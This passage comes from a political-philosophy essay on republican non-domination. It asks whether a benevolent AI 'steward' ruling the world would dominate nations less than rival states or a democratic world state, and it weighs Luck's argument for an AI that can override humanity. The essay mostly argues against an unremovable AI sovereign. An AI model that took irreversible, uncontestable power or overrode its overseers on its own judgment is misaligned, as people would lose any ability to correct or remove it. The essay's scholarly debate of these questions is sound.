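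That leaves a global state, which Wood wants to keep very small. It would give all nations equal rights, enforce those rights with its own troops and ensure that no country was poor enough to be at another's mercy. Its members would need to be able to contest its decisions through courts, protests, the press and official watchdogs. He suggests it might grow from an alliance such as NATO, whose members already trust each other not to invade. Small neighbouring countries would join to gain a say over the much larger union beside them, then their neighbours would, and so on. He concedes that small countries outside the union would be more dominated in the meantime, and that the superpowers would have the most to lose by joining.

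An AI steward meets most of Wood's conditions easily. It can enforce equal rights, abolish extreme poverty and let its subjects protest freely. But Wood also requires protest to be effective. On his account, power stops being arbitrary when its holder would face consequences for ignoring the people it affects, and the steward would face none. All his objections to a league of well-behaved states therefore apply to a well-behaved steward.

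It also raises a difficulty for his own global state, which would command the strongest armed forces on earth. Wood argues that the people this state watches over would also watch it. This is reasonable if the state depends on human beings. A world president who wanted to close the world's courts would need soldiers to surround them, clerks to process the arrests and member states to keep paying their taxes, and any of these might refuse. If machines did the work of the soldiers and clerks, protests and lawsuits would be much less able to restrain the president. Wood's argument therefore supports only a global sovereign that depends on its subjects.

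His dilemma may also be too strict, since it assumes that peoples need a guarantee against being bullied. If domination comes in degrees, they could become much freer in a world where others could still bully them but would suffer for it. Pettit hopes for roughly this kind of world.

### Pettit's remedies under a single great power

Pettit rejects both a benevolent despot at home and a benevolent policeman abroad because the people they protected would depend on the protector's goodwill for their safety. In his 2016 article, he grants that a world state, or a world without states, might serve the republican ideal better than the present system. He sets both aside because he thinks states are here to stay. If one state dissolved itself, another would take over its territory, and he thinks it highly unlikely that all states would dissolve themselves together.

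In his earlier article on the law of peoples, he proposes international agencies, common standards of argument and alliances of the weak as ways to make a world of states less dominating. A fair comparison should set the steward against a world that uses these remedies as well as it can, not just against the world as it is. It also matters whether the remedies would still work under a steward, because if they did, people could have its protection without being wholly at its mercy.

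International agencies give weak states somewhere to challenge strong ones. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization that American restrictions on online gambling broke a trade agreement. It won, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. The United States still didn't open its market. Laborde and Ronzoni, quoted by Lovett, say that such bodies often amplify the power of strong states because strong states shaped them.

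A trade court might work better under a steward than it did for Antigua, since the steward could make every state obey. But if a country complained about the steward's own rules, the court could not force the steward to comply, just as it could not force the United States. The steward would also face less pressure to comply, because the United States at least had other trading partners whose opinion mattered to it. The court could still investigate, publish its findings and help peoples discover that they had the same complaint.

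The common standards of argument that Pettit expects citizens to build up through debate can also develop among states, where the reasons a government gives now limit what it can say later. They have some force there because a state that flouts them loses cooperation it needs. The standards could survive under a steward, which might argue in terms everyone shared and more honestly than governments do. But if the steward needed no cooperation, they would influence its decisions only as far as it cared about them.

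Alliances are the protection against domination that most plainly depends on there being several powers. Suppose five states have strengths of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the strength of an alliance is the sum of its members'. The strongest state can defeat any one of the others, but seven possible alliances could overpower it. The second and third states together have 7, for example, and even the three weakest together have 6. The strongest state therefore has reason not to demand too much of the others. If a steward with a strength of 100 is added, no alliance of states could overpower it, because all five together have only 15.

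Alliances can also refuse to trade or work, but that is no threat to a steward that can run the ports itself. Of the three remedies, alliances disappear, while agencies and common standards can still inform the steward but not constrain it. These remedies would be much more useful before a steward took power, when five states that could still outmatch an AI system might agree to stop it, or its owner, from becoming one.

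### Counting masters

One simple way to compare domination under rival states and under a steward is to count the pairs in which one party dominates another. Suppose for now that each of the five states dominates every weaker one. The strongest dominates four states, the second strongest dominates three, and so on, which makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs. A steward that protected the states from each other would eliminate all ten but add five, because it would dominate each state itself.

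| State | Masters without a steward | Masters under a steward |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 |
| Weakest | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

The three weakest states now have fewer masters, the second strongest has exchanged one master for another, and only the strongest has more. The steward's advantage grows with the number of states. Among n states, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of master and subject without a steward and n with one. For two states, the steward makes things worse by creating two pairs instead of one, and for three it makes no difference. For the 193 members of the United Nations, it would replace 18,528 pairs with 193.

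But a stronger state doesn't always dominate a weaker one. On Wood's account, a state escapes domination when others can't interfere with it without penalty. Germany is much stronger than Denmark, yet it couldn't seize Danish territory, or even close its market to Danish goods, without serious harm to itself. Many of the 18,528 pairs of states therefore shouldn't count as cases of domination. Bolivia, for example, probably has no power over Bhutan.

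Pettit also held in 1997 that domination varies in extent, meaning how many choices it covers, and in intensity, meaning how little stands in its way. We can account for both by weighting each pair: we multiply the share of the weaker party's important decisions that the stronger could interfere in by the share of those in which nothing would deter it. Suppose a stronger state could interfere in 20 of every 100 such decisions, and that likely losses and allies would deter it in half of those. The pair then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the ten pairs together have a weight of 1. Suppose the steward could interfere in, say, 90 of every 100 decisions, and nothing would deter it. Its domination of each state then has a weight of 0.9, for a total of 4.5 across the five states. On these figures, the steward more than quadruples the amount of domination.

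Other figures would reverse the result. If a stronger state could interfere in 60 of every 100 decisions, and would be deterred in only a sixth of those, each pair would have a weight of 0.5 and the ten pairs would total 5. With five states, the steward reduces the total whenever the average pair of states has more than half the weight of the steward's hold on one state. With 193 states, the average pair would need only about a hundredth of the weight of that hold. Nobody knows how to measure these weights, and a small change in the estimates could reverse the result.

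It is also unclear whether the weights should be added up at all. Unlike a country with one complete master, a country with four partial masters can sometimes play one off against another, as Greek cities did with Rome and Antiochus, and as many newly independent states did with Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Someone who cared most about avoiding the worst possible position would prefer the four, even if their combined weight were greater.

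The count also leaves out the ten old pairs, though the steward has only suspended them. It could stand aside at any time and let the strongest state do as it liked with the others. The weakest state is safe from its four neighbours only as long as the steward wants it to be, so its safety depends entirely on one will. A republican would say that this is what having a master means. A defender of the steward can answer that the state used to depend on the wills of four unfriendly neighbours.

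### Whether some alliance could always overpower anyone

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that republican freedom is impossible. Laws protect a person only because enough other people are willing to uphold them, and those people could instead turn on her together. If an unused power to interfere is enough to make someone unfree, then everyone in every society is unfree, because some large enough group could overpower them.

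This objection would greatly help the steward's defenders. In Wood's ideal of five equally strong states, no state could defeat another alone, but any two or more could together defeat one of the others. Each state's four neighbours could form eleven such alliances: six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. Each state would therefore have eleven possible masters, making 55 cases of possible domination in all. A steward strong enough to prevent every such alliance would be each state's only master, reducing the 55 cases to five. More generally, if nobody can ever be free in the republican sense, we may as well judge arrangements by how likely people are to suffer interference, and by that measure a dependably kind steward does very well.

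Pettit answers that the chance of such a group forming is a risk of domination, not domination itself. But some cases fall in between. Two states with a secret treaty and a joint command, for example, are already a danger to their neighbour, and it isn't clear at what point in forming that alliance they became dangerous.

Another answer is that people who could gang up on someone could also defend her. If two of the five equal states attack a third, the remaining two can come to its aid, making it three against two. If neighbours help each other in this way, only groups of three or four attackers would still outnumber the defenders. Each state faces five such groups, so 25 of the 55 threats remain, and those need wider agreement among the attackers. Institutions such as mutual defence treaties can make this help more likely. Nobody could come to the victim's aid against a steward. Even if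 Simpson were right that nobody can be completely free, people would still have reason to prefer a danger they could organise against.

### A democratic world state and Ronzoni's three aims

Counting treats domination as a single quantity. In *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, Ronzoni (2017) argues that republican institutions should do three things: prevent excessive concentrations of power, bring informal power (such as a corporation's hold over a poor country) under institutional control, and encourage citizens to be active and vigilant. Ronzoni thinks these aims often conflict, because an institution strong enough to control the corporations is itself a concentration of power and may be too large and distant for citizens to watch.

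The three aims allow us to consider another alternative to the steward, a democratic world state that Koenig-Archibugi calls the universal republic. It would have the power to make and enforce binding rules on an important range of issues and to collect taxes, though it could share these powers with national governments. Its citizens would choose their leaders in free, fair and frequent elections, and would have the right to organise, to speak and to get information from independent sources. They would vote for its institutions directly, not only through their national governments. It might begin with some countries and admit others that wanted to join.

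| Aim | AI steward | Today's states | Democratic world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse power | Fails, since one agent has the last word | Partly succeeds, though a few states are far stronger than the rest | Less dispersed than now, but elections, courts and member states divide it |
| Control informal power | Controls everyone's except its own | Does badly, because capital and companies can move | Should do well |
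| Encourage vigilant citizens | People can watch but can't enforce | Ranges from very well to not at all | Uncertain at such a size |

The steward seems to do best at controlling informal power, since it could tax any company and stop any state from bullying its neighbours. But if it rules because it is more capable than everyone else, the largest informal power would be its own, which no institution granted or can limit.

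The steward's subjects could be vigilant with good information and no fear of punishment, which is more than most citizens have now. Whether that is enough depends on what vigilance is meant to achieve. Macdonald's *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism* revives Pettit's early term "antipower" for organised action that pushes back against public power. Macdonald distinguishes between taking part in the authorisation or decisions of a powerful body, such as a state, and being subject to them. Citizens of a democracy do both, but people under a steward would only be subject to it. Macdonald also argues that institutions alone can't create antipower, because it depends partly on a society's material and cultural conditions. A steward could set up complaints offices everywhere and still not give people antipower, since it wouldn't need them as workers or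 customers.

Today's states do poorly on informal power and meet the other two aims very unevenly. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on almost any new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, while a North Korean who criticises the government risks a prison camp. For the North Korean, a steward that protected free speech would be better on two of the three aims, and arguably on all three, since she already lives under a very concentrated power.

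The world state column is the most contested. According to Lovett, most republicans doubt that anyone could hold a world state accountable, because people from very different cultures share few standards for judging it and often don't trust each other. One exception is José Luis Martí, whose essay "A global republic to prevent global domination", in the collection *Neo-republicanismo*, makes the republican case for global institutions that could govern the powers no single state can control. Among older critics, Kant feared that a world government would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the prospect of one would invite states to prepare for a world civil war.

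Koenig-Archibugi complains that political theorists have often dismissed the idea of a world state by citing Kant, instead of looking at the two centuries of evidence since. He agrees with Ronzoni that republicans must balance the three aims, but adds that we can't learn from philosophy how far a given institution would achieve them. In his book, he uses data on existing states to simulate a world state, and concludes that one could come into being and last without turning into a despotism. This evidence is limited because every state in the data has had other states around it. A citizen who disliked her government could often flee abroad, and a government that went badly wrong might face foreign pressure. Under a world state or a global steward, there would be no countries outside its control to offer refuge or apply pressure.

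If a democratic world state is feasible, it is a better republican choice than a steward. It could do most of what makes a steward attractive, such as taxing mobile companies and keeping the peace, and people could vote its leaders out. The case for a steward therefore requires that humans can't build such a state, or can't build it soon enough. That may be true. Pettit's point about states being locked in is strong, and Wood's story about a growing alliance depends on a first group of countries handing over command of their armies.

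The comparison also has to allow for mistakes. Ronzoni sees a modest case for changing global institutions step by step, because a gradual change is a controlled experiment that people can reverse if it goes wrong. A world of states could later form a union, and a union's members could later leave or reform it. Either could also install a steward later if there were still good reason to. But nobody could remove the steward, so an error about its character, or about how people would feel after living under it, would be permanent. The deaths in a nuclear war would be permanent too, so people who think that rival states are very likely to destroy each other should give reversibility less weight. They should also explain why a treaty or a more limited AI couldn't prevent the war.

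### Whether people should always refuse to be dominated

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, offers another defense of friendly AI. He accepts for the sake of argument Sparrow's claim that it would dominate people, but questions whether domination is always bad. He first applies Sparrow's argument to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or be God's equal. God's perfect goodness wouldn't change this, since by Sparrow's reasoning even a benevolent ruler dominates people. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, people should want there to be no God. Anyone who would like God to exist, including an atheist who would be glad to be wrong, has to reject one of the argument's premises.

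Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. In his story, a friendly AI helps humanity transform itself, and the new technologies gradually corrupt people. To protect their luxuries, they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one version the AI can't act against human interests, so humanity wipes out or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other version the AI is able to act against those interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom, the most freedom they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons. He finds some support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but can't avoid it altogether without depriving them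 of intimacy and care.

The example about God is weaker than it looks. Someone who wishes God didn't exist is wishing away a being who, if believers are right, already exists and is good by nature. A steward doesn't exist yet, so people can decline to build one without wishing anyone out of existence, and if they did build it, its goodness would depend on how well they did the job. The example of parents doesn't carry over easily either, as Luck partly admits, because children grow up, and until then courts can remove them from abusive parents.

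Luck also quotes a remark in Pettit's 1997 book that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could keep up the kind of republic Pettit described. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only rhetorical. Even if Pettit meant it seriously, the remark gives very little support to rule by a steward, because he was worrying that ordinary people might not be good enough to run institutions that check power, not proposing that a better creature should rule without checks.

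The story about the aliens is harder to answer. No people's sovereign liberties include exterminating others, but Pettit would still want people to control the power that stops them. In this story, everyone who could control that power is complicit in the extermination, and the victims, who alone would vote against it, have no vote. The same problem could arise without aliens. People alive now could ruin the planet for those born in two hundred years, or go on treating animals with great cruelty, and a perfectly democratic world state might support them.

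Luck's exception is real, but at most it justifies an AI that can prevent grave wrongs to those who can't take part in politics. That is much less than a steward, and close to the guardian among the four designs. His own standard, that people should have as much freedom as is compatible with stopping them for the right reasons, also counts against giving the AI more power. An AI that kept setting tariffs after the world's peoples had become able to set them tolerably well would hold more power than this standard allows, and nobody could make it give that power back.
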